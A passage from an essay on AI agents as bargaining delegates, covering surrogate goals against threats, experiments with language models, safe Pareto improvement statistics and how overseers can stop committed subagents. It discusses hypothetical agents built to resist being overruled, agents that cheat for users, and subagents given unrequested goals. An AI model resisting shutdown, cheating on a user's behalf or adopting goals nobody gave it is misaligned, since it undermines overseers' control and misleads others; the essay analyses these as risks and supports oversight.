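In the three-step method, the model that decides whether to give in has ordinary preferences. It cares about rumours, and another step has rewritten the company's threat as a threat to spread them. This could make the arrangement easier for a rival to check. He would need to confirm that the rewriting step works and that the same model answers both kinds of threat, but he wouldn't need to find a preference for unburnt money in its weights. He would still have to trust the owner not to remove the step.

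These experiments are an early test of the idea. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than those of 2026. In preliminary tests, some never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write detailed instructions to get usable behaviour. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might respond to negative advertisements with positive ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

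Most importantly, nobody in the experiments chose which threat to make. The results show that a model can respond to a harmless threat much as it would to a harmful one. But the surrogate goal is meant to get a blackmailer to switch to the harmless threat, and the results don't show that one would.

### How often is there an improvement to find?

A threat to burn money works as a substitute because it costs the rival as much as the advertisements would. Other conflicts may have no such substitute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, estimated how common safe improvements are by generating 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. The table shows the percentage of games in which they found an improvement with different types of agreement.

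| What the players can agree to do | A safe improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain but prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give their delegates other preferences | 6.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The same, with payments between players | 12.1 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Reveal written choices, as in the seaway example | 9.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| The same, with payments between players | 46.3 | 33.0 | 8.4 |

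Delegates with other preferences do worst here. They help only if the original game contains options that no sensible player would choose, and if the players can use those options to build a second game with the same structure and better results. The written choices with payments do much better, but in 71 percent of the games where they help, only one player can gain. The other player loses nothing by agreeing, but has no reason to spend time or money on the agreement.

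In about 97 percent of the games where changing the delegates' preferences helps, both players prefer the same improvement, so they don't need to argue over which one to choose. The first column doesn't show this advantage. Payments make improvements more common but also give the players something new to divide.

Random payoffs may be a poor guide to blackmail, because a random game contains a harmless substitute for a threat only by luck, whereas a real blackmailer who can spend money on advertisements can nearly always burn it instead. The 6.4 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often surrogate goals would work in practice, but it suggests that designers can't assume a safe improvement will be available in every situation an agent meets.

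### People who act through machines

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than they did directly.

In another kind of experiment, members of a group had to contribute enough to reach a shared target or risk losing what they had left. Groups succeeded significantly more often when people chose a ready-made agent or programmed their own. Han and colleagues interpret the agent as a commitment device, because it keeps people from changing course in anger or disappointment at what others just did. Even when people could revise their agents' strategies, they kept aiming for the target and reacted less to a bad first round than people who played without agents.

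These agents are more like the manager who mended the roof than the stubborn brother, because they stick to what their owner wanted at the start. The experiments therefore support delegation as a form of self-control but provide little evidence about whether it works as a bargaining tactic.

In the experiments with a shared target, some people ended up with much more than others, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

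Delegation can also make people less honest. Han and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more likely to cheat through an agent, especially when they could get it to cheat without explicitly telling it to. Language models that try to please their users will often comply. So a person may choose a delegate with different preferences because it will do something she would be ashamed to do herself, and an observer may not be able to tell whether she chose it for that reason or to keep a promise.

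### Who can switch the subagent off?

The seller's subagent is credible only if nobody will make it accept less than 9,000. But AI systems make mistakes and may pursue goals that nobody intended, so a person or organisation with authority over the system needs to be able to correct, retrain or stop it. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts therefore applies here too.

The buyer doesn't have to be certain, though. As when he couldn't see the brother's terms, he will offer 9,000 if he thinks the chance of getting the car for 6,100 is below about 26 percent. The overseer's power to accept a low price matters to him only if the overseer would use it.

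The seller could compromise by making it costly to overrule her subagent. If overruling it costs her 500, the buyer can offer 6,600, knowing that she will pay the 500 and accept. That leaves her with 6,100, the same as if she had never used a subagent. The cost would have to be at least 3,000 to fully protect the 9,000 limit. But if the buyer's own limit turned out to be 8,000, she would lose 2,000 by letting the subagent refuse, and overruling it would cost her more than that.

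A high cost for stopping the subagent would be much worse in an emergency. If the subagent started sending the buyer threats, nobody should hesitate over 3,000 before stopping it. Lohmann's penalty for overruling a central banker was meant to be low enough that a government would still overrule the banker in a disaster. Setting such a penalty requires an estimate of how bad disasters will be, which would be hard to make for disasters involving AI systems.

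It may be better to separate the power to stop the subagent from the power to concede. The overseer could stop the subagent at any time without penalty, but this would end the negotiation without a sale. The buyer would gain nothing by provoking a shutdown, so he would still offer 9,000. This works only if nobody can restart the negotiation with softer instructions before the seller moves abroad.

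This approach fails if the subagent has to do something to keep its commitment. If an agent has promised to retaliate after an attack, switching it off breaks the promise. That is probably a good reason not to build such agents. But the same problem affects surrogate goals, which are meant to make conflicts less harmful. The business owner's agent must be willing to give in when the rival threatens to burn money, but she can switch it off to avoid giving in. If the rival expects this, he will threaten to advertise instead.

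A public log of the overseer's past overrides and the reasons for them could help. Suppose an independent company oversees the seller's subagent and has stopped similar agents four times in 200 negotiations, each time because of a fault and never to accept a lower price. The buyer would then have good reason to put the chance of a convenient override well below 26 percent. But the seller must not be able to edit the log or privately instruct the overseer. Somebody also has to judge whether each stated reason was genuine, as the courts had to when Trump said he had cause to fire Lisa Cook.

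The seller could also bind herself instead of her software, by signing a contract to pay a penalty if she sells the car for less than 9,000. The overseer could still stop the subagent at any time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld favour this general kind of promise because outsiders can enforce it after seeing what happened. But the buyer may persuade whoever would collect the penalty to waive it, as Schelling warned about the bet on the house. A court is also unlikely to enforce a promise to give in to blackmail, so a contract wouldn't help much with surrogate goals.

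Neither the experiments with surrogate goals nor the random games included an overseer, so they provide no evidence about how well any of these compromises would work.

### Whose preferences may a subagent have?

So far, the delegator has been a person who chose a delegate with different preferences. But an AI agent may start subagents without asking anyone, and then it matters whose goals its instructions to them serve.

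Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a Claude model that directs other agents has roughly the role towards them that a user or business customer has towards Claude. If it helps to develop other models, it should shape them only in ways that fit its instructions and the intentions of the people it works for. It shouldn't use this work to spread its own views or preserve its own traits. It also shouldn't undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. OpenAI's Model Spec limits OpenAI's models to goals that follow from their instructions and the Spec itself, and rules out others, such as avoiding shutdown.

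These rules don't prevent a subagent from having different goals from the user. If the seller asks for a negotiator that refuses anything under 9,000, her agent can start one. If she has asked only for a good price, the agent would be taking a risk with her money by starting one, because a buyer with a limit of 8,000 would walk away. The agent should explain this and ask her first.

The same applies to surrogate goals. An agent that decided on its own to care about other people's banknotes would be adding a goal nobody gave it. If the owner wants the agent to have this goal, she should also tell its overseers. Otherwise, they might see it give up a market to stop a rival from burning money, conclude that it was broken, and try to fix it mid-negotiation.

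A user may authorise a stubborn negotiator, but under Anthropic's rules her agent shouldn't prevent overseers from stopping that negotiator, even if this would get her a better price. The paperclip system's vengeful successor would also break the rules, because no person asked for it to be vengeful and it was built to be hard to change.

Developers publish rules for how they want their models to behave, but a model may not follow them. The rules also affect negotiations, because the other side can read them. A buyer who knows that the seller's subagent runs on a Claude model can learn from Claude's constitution that the subagent isn't supposed to resist being stopped. The seller then has to convince him that the people who can stop it won't stop it just to sell the car.
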